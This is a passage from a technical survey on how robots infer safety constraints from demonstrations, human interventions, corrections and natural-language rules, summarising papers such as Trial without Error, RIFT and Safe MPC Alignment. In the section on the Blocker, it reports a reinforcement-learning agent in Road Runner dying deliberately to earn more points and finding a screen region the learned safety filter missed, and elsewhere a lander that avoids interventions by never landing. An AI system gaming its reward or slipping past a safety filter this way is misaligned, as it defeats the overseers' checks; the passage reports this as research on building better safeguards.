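### The tube in place of the failure set

Demonstrations of more tasks can rule out constraints that the learner inferred wrongly, but only in places where an expert can safely go. The robot in this example always rolls one more cell before it can stop. A sensible driver fetching a parcel with it will not go from the start into A or from the goal into C, because the robot would then roll onto the cable in B. The demonstrations therefore never show that A and C are free, however many tasks the learner watches. A learner that forbids driving into A, B or C has found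 this robot's backward reachable tube, but the failure set is only B.

Qadri and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that maximizing reward while avoiding the failure set has the same solutions as maximizing the same reward while avoiding the whole tube. Anyone who avoids the failure set forever must also stay out of the tube, because failure is inevitable once inside, and anyone who stays out of the tube also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains it. Safe demonstrations alone therefore cannot distinguish the two constraints.

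A theorem then shows which of the two an idealized learner recovers. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy that gets a bonus for randomness, so the policy visits every state at least occasionally. The expert gets the same bonus but respects the true constraint, so it visits every state outside the tube and none inside. The learner then trains a classifier to separate the two sets of visited states. With unlimited data, the best classifier gives state s the score

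c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is how often each policy visits s. The score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, which is the tube.

This is a best case. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, and the formula is infinite there too, so a learner trained on real data forbids those states as well as the tube. Qadri and colleagues note that combining several tasks eases this problem. Their proof also assumes that disturbances such as wind are always as harmful as possible. On a calm day, a driver might pass unharmed through a state from which a strong gust would have caused a crash, and the learner would then mark that state as safe.

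They tested the result on a simulated car, described by its position and heading. The car moves forward at a speed of 0.6 by default, and wind can push it at up to 0.6 along each of the two axes. An agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5 in either direction, while a sluggish version is limited to 0.7 for both. A round obstacle of radius 1 sits in the middle. An agile car facing the obstacle can back away at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest wind, which reaches about 0.85 when it blows diagonally. The sluggish car can back away at only 0.1, so it has to turn aside early.

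For each version, Qadri and colleagues trained expert policies with access to the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations between different starts and goals. They ran the multi-task game on these demonstrations and compared the result with the true tube, which they computed separately on a grid of eight million points. In their plots, the learned regions resemble the tubes, and the sluggish car's region is larger. The reported accuracy scores are less helpful because, according to the caption, they compare the learned regions with the failure set rather than the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the limited number of tasks, each of which required training a full policy.

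The experiment also suggests why people had overlooked the difference. Earlier work on learning constraints often used simulated robots that could stop or swerve almost at once. Such a robot's tube is hardly larger than its failure set, so a learner that finds the tube appears to have found the obstacle itself.

### Moving a constraint to another robot

An engineer may want to reuse a constraint learned from one robot on another, but it may be too strict for the second robot. The car needs 25 metres to stop on a dry track and 50 on a wet one. A learner that observed it only on the wet track would forbid approaching a tree at full speed within 50 metres. On the dry track, this rule makes the car brake at twice the necessary distance. Qadri and colleagues conclude that any constraint transferred from a sluggish robot to an agile one is overcautious in the same way, and that in some cases it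 may leave the agile robot no permitted way to do its task.

Conversely, demonstrations from a very agile robot yield a constraint close to the failure set. A sluggish robot can use this constraint without becoming too cautious because, by the lemma, a planner that avoids the failure set for the whole run finds the same policies as one that avoids the robot's own tube. However, the planner has to look ahead using the sluggish robot's dynamics. A safety filter that used the agile robot's region as the sluggish robot's tube would not brake until the last 25 metres, on a track where the car needs 50.

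Qadri and colleagues also expect a constraint transferred from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one to make the sluggish robot too cautious. This doesn't seem to follow from their definitions. The sluggish robot's tube contains the more agile robot's tube, so staying out of its own tube also keeps it out of the borrowed one. On the wet track, the car must begin braking at 50 metres anyway, so a rule about the last 25 doesn't restrict it further.

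To recover the failure set itself, they propose collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. In the corridor, combining the constraints learned from a robot that can stop anywhere and one that rolls on would forbid only B. They have not tested this, and if one learned constraint wrongly permits a dangerous state, the combined constraint permits it too. They also suggest defining constraints on features that do not depend on the dynamics.

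The tube is still worth learning. A safety filter for the robot that gave the demonstrations needs it, and the learner obtains it without anyone specifying the failure set.

### A ban or a high price

The short corridor might not be banned. Its floor might be rough, and the driver might dislike it. If crossing B lowers the driver's reward by more than two points, the long corridor is the better route, and the recordings look exactly as they would with a cable on the floor. Chou and colleagues give this problem as a reason for requiring a known reward. When a constraint is represented as a penalty, it is unclear whether a motion was made to avoid the penalty or to do the task more efficiently.

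The ambiguity also applies to limits on average cost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where the constraint is known but the reward is not. They prove that a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a suitable penalty subtracted from the reward. They assume a standard regularity condition and a term in the objective, such as a bonus for randomness, that makes the best policy unique.

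For example, take a driver who chooses routes with probability proportional to exp(reward) and may cross B in at most one run out of ten. A driver with no limit but a penalty of about 4.2 points for crossing B behaves identically, since

e^(−4−4.2) / (e^(−4−4.2) + e^(−6)) ≈ 0.1

Recordings of this trip cannot distinguish the two drivers, however many there are, but the drivers behave differently when the trip changes. If the parcel is urgent and each step loses three points instead of one, the driver with the penalty loses 12 + 4.2 = 16.2 points in the short corridor and 18 in the long one. That driver then crosses the cable in about 86% of runs, while the driver with the limit still does so in only 10%.

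Penalties are still attractive because they are easier to learn. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in the game for learning constraints, the weight λ and the constraint c appear only as the product λc. If every positive multiple of a candidate constraint is also a candidate, the learner can absorb λ into c and drop one of the three nested optimizations. This leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior.

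Hugessen and colleagues compared this simpler approach with a version of Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots. With a few stabilizing changes, the simpler approach earned more reward before the first violation on all four summary statistics, and had violations in a smaller share of runs on three of the four. The two systems used different algorithms to train their policies, and results varied a good deal between runs, so they do not claim that the simpler approach is always better.

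Yue and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training but a less favorable one about transfer. They derive upper bounds on how many samples each approach needs. The bound for an explicit constraint is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight the learner gives to a reward one step later. This factor is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. These are worst-case bounds, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

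They then learned both a penalty and an explicit constraint in each of four small grid worlds and tested them in altered versions. The alterations raised the chance of a random move from 5% to 10% and the reward at the goal from 1 to 2, 7 or 15, depending on the world. The penalty was quicker to learn in the original worlds, but in the altered ones it led to policies that entered forbidden cells, while the explicit constraint kept the robot out of them. A penalty that outweighs a reward of 1 may not outweigh a reward of 15, but a explicit constraint rules out forbidden cells regardless of the reward.

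Yue and colleagues also prove that a learned hard constraint transfers to a new setting, but only for actions that the original demonstrations showed to be forbidden and that are also forbidden in the new setting. It gives no protection against dangers that didn't affect the original expert's behavior. When the limit is on average cost, even the explicit constraint loses its guarantee, although it still holds up better than a penalty when the reward changes.

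Hugessen and colleagues answer the worry about transfer by arguing that the function they learn is the same as the one from the more complicated methods, apart from a constant multiple. An engineer can therefore take it out of the reward and impose it as a constraint on the new task, with a new weight. This seems right as long as the function is close to zero wherever the expert goes and positive only where the expert would have gained by going. They add a training term that pushes the function towards zero on the expert's states. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Yue and colleagues tested the case where the function stays in the reward as a penalty.

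In both cases, though, it is the engineer who decides to treat the function as a ban. If the driver merely disliked the rough floor, the robot will still refuse to cross it, even in an emergency. Demonstrations with higher stakes can help distinguish a dislike from a ban. A driver who avoids B on ordinary trips but crosses it when the parcel is urgent dislikes it but does not treat it as banned. One who takes a 50-step detour to avoid B considers crossing it at least as bad as 50 extra steps, but no finite detour can prove that the driver would never cross it.

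### Asking for the missing demonstrations

The learner could request the recordings it lacks, such as a trip that begins at A, instead of using only those it is given. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this. The algorithm represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every point.

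The informative moments in a demonstration are those at which the driver is exactly at the constraint's limit, as beside the bollard. There the way the path bends reveals which direction leads into the forbidden region. The algorithm finds these moments using the KKT conditions and fits the Gaussian process to them. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It draws several constraint functions at random from the Gaussian process, each of which is a plausible guess.
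2. On the boundary of each guess, it finds the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
3. It picks a start and a goal such that the shortest safe route between them should press against the boundary at that point.
4. It requests a demonstration from that start to that goal and refits the Gaussian process.

The third step depends on the shape of the obstacle. If the surface bulges outwards, the algorithm puts the start and the goal on opposite sides of the bulge. A straight line between them would cut through the obstacle, so the expert has to follow the surface. If the surface curves inwards, this would not work, so the algorithm places them along the line perpendicular to the surface. Since the shape isn't known in advance, the algorithm requests both kinds of trip.

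Qiu and colleagues compared the method with one that picks starts and goals at random. The table shows the share of randomly chosen test points that each method classified correctly as allowed or forbidden.

| Simulated system and constraint | Chosen trips | Random trips |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first shape | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second shape | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third shape | 99.56% | 94.92% |
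| Quadcopter, hourglass shape | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the trips cut the share of wrong answers from 5.8% to 0.8%. The improvement was greatest near the edges of the obstacles, where accuracy matters most. Chosen trips also worked better than random ones for a seven-jointed arm, in simulation and on a real arm. Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the arm because its space of positions is hard to sample.

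The tests suited the method well because the learner knew the cost function the demonstrator was minimizing and the demonstrations were locally optimal. Requesting demonstrations also carries some risk, because the algorithm accepts most starts and goals if it considers them at least 55% likely to be safe, and some at 30%. A person who knows the constraint can turn down an unsafe request if they are free to refuse, and the refusal would itself be informative.

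Some gaps remain whatever start and goal the engineer chooses. No choice will get a sensible driver to take the rolling robot from the start into A, so an engineer who wants to learn the failure set would have to request the trip with a different robot. To find out whether the driver is obeying a ban or weighing a penalty, the engineer would have to change how much the trip is worth.

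## Inferring constraints from human interventions and corrections

An *intervention* occurs when a person stops the robot, blocks its action or takes over while it runs. Unlike a demonstration, it shows the learner something the person would not allow. Suppose the robot in the corridor knows nothing about the cable and sets off along the short route. A supervisor lets it enter A but blocks it just before it enters B. The robot can learn from this one block that B is off limits, which it could not learn from any number of recordings of the long corridor.

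The robot cannot learn from the block what to do instead. It could turn back and take the long corridor or stay in A for the rest of the day, and the supervisor would not have to block it again in either case.

We can also infer the cable's location from the block only because the supervisor waited until the last moment. A nervous supervisor might have stopped the robot at the entrance to A. If the robot always rolls one more cell before it can stop, every supervisor has to intervene at that entrance, even one who waits until the last moment. Interventions therefore tend to mark the edge of the backward reachable tube, plus whatever margin the supervisor finds comfortable.

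### Training a classifier to replace the supervisor

Human supervision is tiring and expensive, so one approach is to record a supervisor's decisions for a while and train a program to imitate them. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues built an early system of this kind in *Trial without Error* (2017). At every step, the learning agent proposes an action, and the person either allows it or replaces it with a safe one. If the person replaces it, the agent also receives a penalty. The system stores the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

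A neural network called the Blocker then learns to predict the person's decisions from these records. Once it predicts them well on records it did not train on, it permanently replaces the person. The Blocker is a safety filter whose constraint is learned from a few hours of human decisions.

The network scores each proposed action, and the filter blocks any action that scores above a threshold chosen by the engineer. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through but blocks more harmless ones. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn its task.

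"Trial without Error" tested its system on three Atari games. Nothing in these games is catastrophic, so the researchers picked an outcome in each to stand in for a catastrophe. Two of them supervised the agents for the first 4.5 hours with the games slowed down. The Blocker then supervised for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
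|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents without supervision caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, so reaching zero in two games is a real achievement. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents other than the one it was trained on, including one deliberately trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

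The Blocker has to stay on permanently. Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them, and those agents never stopped causing them. An agent that had mastered Pong still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in a hundred games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the agent's learning and removed the randomness from its choices. Removing the randomness alone did not help, which suggests that further training kept overwriting what the agent had learned about the penalty.

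### How an agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote. If the bird dies at the right moment, the player repeats part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the second. The agent could therefore increase its reward by dying, which the supervisors had forbidden.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent began running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The Blocker probably failed to detect the danger because that position looks different from the rest of the game.

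This region was wrongly permitted, and training led the agent to it. An agent with no reason to die might never have gone to that corner, and then nobody would have noticed the error.

Mistakes in the human labels caused part of the problem. Saunders and colleagues reviewed the 20,000 frames in the training data, spent 20 minutes correcting the labels, and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still one death in every 10,000 frames.

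The cost of the labels limits the method more severely. Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a human needed about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of forbidden actions for training the Blocker, at 0.8 seconds per decision. The agent was a beginner and attempted something forbidden once in every 166 decisions. After it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it did so only about once in 100,000, and at that rate collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. Training a Blocker therefore takes longer when the agent already behaves well. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, "Trial without Error" estimates that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

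The experiments also used only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in ordinary Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. A supervisor could block that mistake only by recognizing the edge of the tube long before anything looked wrong.

Later systems automate more of the supervisor's work. In Pong, the Blocker replaced every forbidden move with "up". *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related design in which a classifier detects unsafe states and then gives control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control, and it keeps learning alongside the robot's own policy. A person can still take over as a last resort.

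### What avoiding interventions leaves open

An engineer can also penalize the robot whenever somebody intervenes, without using a separate classifier, and let reinforcement learning find a policy that nobody needs to interrupt. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyzes what such a robot learns.

They describe the supervisor by a function φ(s, a), the probability of an intervention when the robot takes action a in state s. They describe a policy by d(s, a), the share of its time that it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The intervention functional is then the average intervention probability:

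I(d) = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) φ(s, a)

If policies may choose at random, the possible lists d form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, usually in many more than three dimensions. Because I(d) is a weighted sum, it rises at a steady rate in one direction across this shape, so it reaches its lowest value at a corner, along an edge or across a whole flat side. Each of these is called a *face*, and the policies with the fewest interventions make up the minimal-intervention face.

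How much the robot learns depends on the size of that face. If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best route through the corridors, the only policy on the face is to take the long corridor. If the supervisor steps in only when the robot is about to enter B, the face contains many policies, including taking the long corridor, shuttling between the start and A, and not moving at all. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face. If the difference is small, any policy that triggers no interventions will do the task well.

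The face excludes actions that trigger an intervention. It also excludes actions that don't trigger one themselves but lead to a state where an intervention is unavoidable, because a robot must learn to avoid these too if it is to prevent all interventions.

Lunar Lander, a standard simulated test in which a spacecraft must land on a target area, shows what can go wrong when the face is large. Pronovost and colleagues programmed a supervisor to stop the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. They then trained the craft with RLIF, an existing method that turns interventions into penalties. The craft learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it always obeyed the supervisor's rule but never landed.

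RLIF also gives the policy a bonus for randomness, but no reward for landing. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if some policy can avoid interventions entirely, then as the bonus becomes very small compared with the intervention penalty, the method selects the most random policy that avoids them.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Their remedy starts from a *prior policy*, π₀, that already has some idea of the task, for example because it learned to imitate demonstrations. The new policy should avoid interventions while changing π₀ as little as possible. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, maximizes

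average total of −φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

over the course of a run. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the new policy's choices in state s differ from the old one's, and ω sets how much that difference matters. As ω shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the policy on the minimal-intervention face that departs least from π₀.

Suppose the prior policy takes the short corridor in 70% of runs, takes the long one in 27%, and gets stuck at the start in 3%. A supervisor then blocks every attempt to enter B. If we ignore the discount on later steps, RIFT with a very small ω drops the runs through the short corridor and keeps the others in their old proportions, so the robot takes the long corridor in 27/30 = 90% of runs. It learns to avoid the cable from the interventions, while its preference for reaching the goal comes from the prior.

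Pronovost and colleagues prove that the resulting policy never needs more interventions than the prior policy, and needs fewer unless the prior already had as few as possible. They cannot prove the same about task performance, because whenever the face contains more than one list d, any rule for choosing among them will choose badly for some possible reward.

In Pronovost and colleagues' main experiments, an expert policy trained on the true reward acts as the supervisor. It steps in when the robot's action is worse than its own by more than a set amount. They then degraded this supervisor in several ways. The table shows how often the craft completed the landing task.

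| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in at once | 62% | 99% |
| Steps in 16 steps late | 39% | 99% |
| Steps in 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses each needed intervention with 90% probability | 45% | 99% |
| Stops 90% of good runs for no reason | 67% | 91% |
| Stops 99% of good runs for no reason | 59% | 61% |

RIFT still works very well when the supervisor is slow or inattentive. Its performance suffers more when the supervisor stops the robot unnecessarily, because the robot gets no data on what would have happened next. When unnecessary stops end nearly every run, RIFT no longer outperforms RLIF.

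The method depends on the prior policy containing information that the interventions lack. To check this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior on the interventions alone. This prior landed successfully in almost half of its runs, and RIFT did not noticeably improve it.

A good prior can't replace missing safety information. In one test, the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal motion and never stopped it for descending too fast. Crashing was therefore wrongly treated as permitted, and the prior was not enough to keep some of the RIFT policies from crashing into the ground.

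No people took part in these experiments. RIFT also produces a policy rather than an explicit constraint, so an engineer cannot extract what the robot has learned about danger and use it in a safety filter for another task.

### One correction as a cut

A *directional correction* indicates which way the robot should change its action, but not by how much. For example, a passenger might nudge the steering wheel to the left. Xie and colleagues' method, Safe MPC Alignment, learns an explicit constraint from such corrections. In model predictive control (MPC), the robot plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first action and then plans again.

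Let ξ be the planned motion. The constraint allows it if g(ξ) ≤ 0, where

g(ξ) = f₀(ξ) + θ₁f₁(ξ) + … + θᵣfᵣ(ξ)

The engineer chooses the features f, such as how close the plan comes to various points in space. The learner has to find the r weights θ. It starts with a box of possible values, which is its hypothesis class, and picks a guess near the middle. The robot then makes the plan that minimizes

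B(ξ, θ) = C(ξ) − μ ln(−g(ξ))

C is the known cost of the task, such as distance to the target, and μ is a small positive number. The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the edge of the constraint, and this pushes the robot away.

Xie and colleagues assume that two things are true under the true weights when a person corrects the robot. The current plan is still safe, since people usually correct a robot before an accident. The correction also points, on average, in a direction that lowers B. A correction may serve the task, safety or both, but safety receives more weight as the plan gets closer to the true limit.

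Each assumption gives an inequality that is linear in θ. With two weights, each possible θ is a point in the plane. Each correction rules out everything on one side of a straight line, and sometimes a further piece along a second line. The first line always passes through the current guess, because the robot's plan is already the best one for that guess and no small push could lower B if the guess were right.

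When only one distance is unknown, the robot can narrow it down by repeatedly trying the midpoint of the remaining range. Suppose the distance a user wants it to keep from a vase is known to be between 0 and 80 centimetres. The robot tries 40. If the user pushes it away, it rules out everything below 40 and tries 60. The strength of the push doesn't matter, which helps because people are not good at judging it.

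### How many corrections it takes

Each cut passes through the current guess, so if the guess is near the edge of the remaining region, the cut might remove only a small part of that region. Xie and colleagues therefore use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region as their guess. Each correction then leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the region's volume.

Correct cuts never remove the weights that the user would accept. If those weights include a ball of radius ρ, the volume can't shrink below that ball, and the process must end. The number of corrections is at most

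K = ln(volume of the ball / volume of the starting box) / ln(1 − 1/r)

rounded up. Xie and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, each between −6 and 2, and a ρ of 0.02. The formula gives 16 corrections. They print 17.28, which is what it gives if one leaves out the factor π in the area of the disc. In 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed 11.8 on average. A method that also treats the size of each correction as meaningful needed about 240.

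The bound grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of weights, but it can overestimate how many corrections are needed. For a simulated two-joint arm with five weights, the bound is 69 corrections, while the method needed between 25 and 30.

The bound limits the number of corrections but not the number of accidents. The robot may still leave the region the user considers safe while it is learning, so Xie and colleagues provide an emergency stop. The bound also depends on ρ, which an engineer has to guess because nobody knows how much variation a user would accept.

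### Detecting that no constraint fits

Xie and colleagues prove that when the starting box does not contain the right weights, the guesses move towards the edge of the box and the remaining region shrinks to zero volume there. This is a useful warning, because most methods would return the best available constraint without any sign that it was wrong.

The proof describes what happens as the number of corrections goes to infinity. In practice, the algorithm reports failure if the guess is within a small distance of the edge once the allowed number of corrections has been used. Xie and colleagues say only that the hypothesis class is *likely* to be wrong in that case, and a correct weight near the edge would also trigger a failure report. In a pendulum test with a box that was too small, the guesses moved to the edge and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

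The theorem covers weights that lie outside the box, but it is less clear what happens if the features cannot express the user's rule, because the method assumes that some weights describe it. For example, if a robot carrying soup has features for its position but none for its speed, no choice of weights will stop it from braking too hard and spilling the soup.

The check might also miss a user's mistake. Every cut is permanent, so one wrong correction can remove the right weights. By the logic of the theorem, later guesses would then probably collect along the mistaken cut, which usually runs through the middle of the box, but the algorithm checks only the box's edges.

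### Trials with people

Xie and colleagues recruited 15 students to try the method on two simulated games and a real robot. In one game, the students used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a gate whose position it was not given. In the other, they taught a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot, to reach through a narrow slot. They taught the real Franka arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past, by pushing on the arm itself.

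| Task | Trials | Successful | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate (simulated) | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm and slot (simulated) | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water (real arm) | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

A trial failed if the user gave up or made more than 25 corrections in the games or 15 with the real arm. Both limits are small, and the pouring task took fewer corrections than the "tens" mentioned in the paper's abstract. Xie and colleagues suggest that this was because many ways of pouring were acceptable and people could see the real arm better than one on a screen.

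The pouring result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Users taught the arm with the nozzle sealed, and once they were satisfied, the researchers opened it and ran the motion again. A trial counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink, even if some landed on the floor.

The drone's learned constraint was also incomplete. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept flying too high and people kept correcting it near the gate's top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate. Corrections, like demonstrations, reveal only the parts of a constraint that affect the task.

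Wrong corrections were the main reason for failed trials. In one, a user mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and could not undo the effect afterwards. Xie and colleagues propose loosening each cut slightly or using statistics to discard suspicious corrections, but they have not tested either.

### Why people step in

A learner that treats interventions as evidence about safety has to assume that people intervene because of danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined when people actually intervene. Eight participants familiar with remote control of robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, and they could take over at any time with a special mouse. The study recorded about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled about 40,000.

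To judge these steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate V(s), which is higher the closer state s is to success. They first compared the robot's action with the reference policy's action at each moment. The robot's actions were about as good just before an intervention as at other times, so a single bad action doesn't explain why people intervened.

Recent progress better explained when people took over. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured it as V(now) − V(k steps ago) and found that it was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. People tended to take over when the robot had stalled or was losing progress.

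This pattern is real but weak. The best rule, based on stalled progress, caught 60.6% of the interventions in held-out data, but only 17.5% of the moments it picked were true interventions. A rule based on bad individual actions scored 44.9% and 11.4%, and random guessing scored 8.4% on both measures.

The corrections were not very good. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, where chance would give 50%. By the reference policy's estimate, the robot's path to the goal after an average corrective action was about 3.2 times as long as the best path, compared with 1.9 times for human demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person stepped in.

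These figures may be too harsh, because the reference policy does each task in its own way, and a person who grasps an object from the other side may score badly while doing nothing wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute part of the gap between people and the trained robot to these differences in strategy.

The study also doesn't show how people would supervise a robot near a child or a hot stove, because nothing in the three tasks was dangerous. Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. The study does show that people can take over for reasons other than danger, and a log of takeovers usually doesn't record the reason.

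### What follows for the learner

A Blocker that mistakes a supervisor's impatience for a sign of danger will forbid safe regions. Suppose the robot fumbles while fetching a parcel from A, and the supervisor takes over to speed things up. A classifier that treats every takeover as a sign of danger would learn that A is unsafe. Saunders and colleagues avoided this because their supervisors blocked only actions they considered catastrophic and allowed those that were merely poor. An ordinary user with one button for everything will not make that distinction.

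The results on avoiding interventions also depend on how realistic the supervisor is. In most of their tests, Pronovost and colleagues used a supervisor that reacts to a single bad action, which the eight participants did not do. RIFT did well in their tests with delayed interventions, which are closer to the behavior of a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise several learning methods, including RLIF, on two simulated tasks. They report that RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 steps allowed on one task and the 12,000 allowed on the other.

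Safe MPC Alignment has some protection, because it expects corrections to serve the task as well as safety. But it assumes that the robot's task cost C is right. Suppose C gives speed too little weight, so a robot creeps past a vase and an impatient user pushes it forward. Because C is fixed, the learner can account for the push only by loosening its estimate of the constraint. This error is dangerous because it allows the robot closer to the vase.

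Teegavarapu and colleagues instead propose Q-OIL, a method for robots that are learning a task. It rewards the steps during which a person is in control, reasoning that even clumsy help points towards something worth exploring. Q-OIL has to keep that reward from spreading to the steps just before the takeover, or the robot would learn to value situations in which people had to rescue it. RLIF penalizes those same earlier steps. The two methods are compatible in principle, but neither lets the robot determine whether it was in danger or merely slow.

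### Asking about safety separately

One way to avoid the confusion is to ask people only about safety. A reviewer can watch a recorded segment of the robot's behavior and mark the whole segment as safe or unsafe. This removes the time pressure and takes less work than judging every step.

However, a label on a whole stretch is less precise than a block. If a reviewer marks a run through the short corridor as unsafe, the label adds nothing to what the learner could already infer from the driver's detour. "Safe" labels are more informative because they clear every cell the robot visited, just as the driver's parcel trips cleared A and C. But the robot has to drive over the cable before anyone can mark the run as unsafe, so this kind of feedback suits simulators and minor harms better than serious harms.

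A supervisor could also explain why they intervened. Saunders and colleagues suggested in 2017 that people add an explanation of what caused each catastrophe, so that a Blocker could learn from fewer examples. Explanations would take extra time, but they would distinguish between interventions that look the same when the supervisor only presses a button. For example, "you were about to hit the cable" and "you were taking too long" require opposite changes to the constraint.

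## Inferring constraints from language

A supervisor who explains why they stopped the robot is using language to teach a constraint. People can also state a rule before the robot has done anything wrong. Saying "keep away from the wet floor" takes two seconds and tells the robot what to avoid, which it would otherwise have to infer from a demonstrated detour.

When a person gives a robot a rule about a wet floor in ordinary language, the robot's software has to work out what kind of rule it is, find the wet floor in the camera image, express the rule in numbers and check each action against it.

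### From a sentence to a blocked action

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system for wheeled robots that carries out these steps one at a time. For example, a cleaner might tell a delivery robot to keep away from the wet floor.

1. The system parses the sentence. A large language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, fills in a form with five fields: the kind of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. The result might be "exclusion zone, wet floor, 0.5 metres", with no speed limits.
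2. It finds the wet floor. One vision program marks the pixels that roughly match the words, and another divides the image into regions with accurate edges but no names. The system keeps the regions that overlap enough with the marked pixels and uses a depth camera to place them on a map.
3. It turns the rule into a failure set. If l(x) is the distance from the robot to the wet region in state x, the failure set contains the states where l(x) − 0.5 ≤ 0.
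4. It enforces the rule with a safety filter, which simulates many possible motions over the next few moments and estimates the largest margin the robot can still keep.

The filter overrides the planner's command when that margin would fall to 0.25 metres, the robot's radius. In the simulations, the robot had a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and could brake at 3 m/s², so it needed 0.375 metres to stop from full speed. If it drove straight at the puddle at that speed, the filter would have to start braking about 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.375 ≈ 1.1 metres away.

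The cleaner's sentence describes only the failure set, so it would suit a robot with worse brakes just as well.

Each step can go wrong. The cleaner never mentioned a distance, so the language model had to make up the 0.5 metres. It might also take "wet floor" to mean the yellow warning sign.

Clear water is hard to see, and if the vision programs miss the puddle, the robot will drive through it. If they mark the whole floor as wet, the robot can't move. Feng and colleagues list missed objects, oversized regions and drift in the robot's estimate of its own position among the causes of failure.

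The form has no field for "until it dries". The filter tries 50 random sequences of commands at a time and looks only a short way ahead, so Feng and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee. It also assumes that the robot moves exactly as predicted, which is doubtful on a wet floor.

### Predicting which squares a sentence forbids

An early system learned the first three steps together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HazardWorld, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent collects objects while obeying a written rule. One version is a grid with patches of lava, water and grass, and the other has a robot among obstacles. Crowd workers wrote 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for the robot, based on pictures of these worlds. Some rules limit how often the agent may do something, some set a minimum distance, and some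 depend on order, such as a rule against walking on water after walking on grass.

In the grid, a neural network called the constraint interpreter takes the rule and the 7-by-7 block of squares that the agent can see. It returns

- a mask, with a 1 on each square it predicts to be forbidden and a 0 elsewhere, and
- a number, its estimate of how many violations the rule allows.

If a rule lets the agent walk on lava up to five times, the interpreter should output a mask with 1s on the lava and the number 5. For rules about order, the interpreter also stores where the agent has been, so that it can mark water as forbidden once the agent has crossed grass. Yang and colleagues then train a policy with constrained reinforcement learning, using the mask as the cost.

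The interpreter was trained on the correct mask for each example, computed from the true cost function, so an expert still had to write every rule as code. The benefit is that a user can later phrase one of these rules in a new way.

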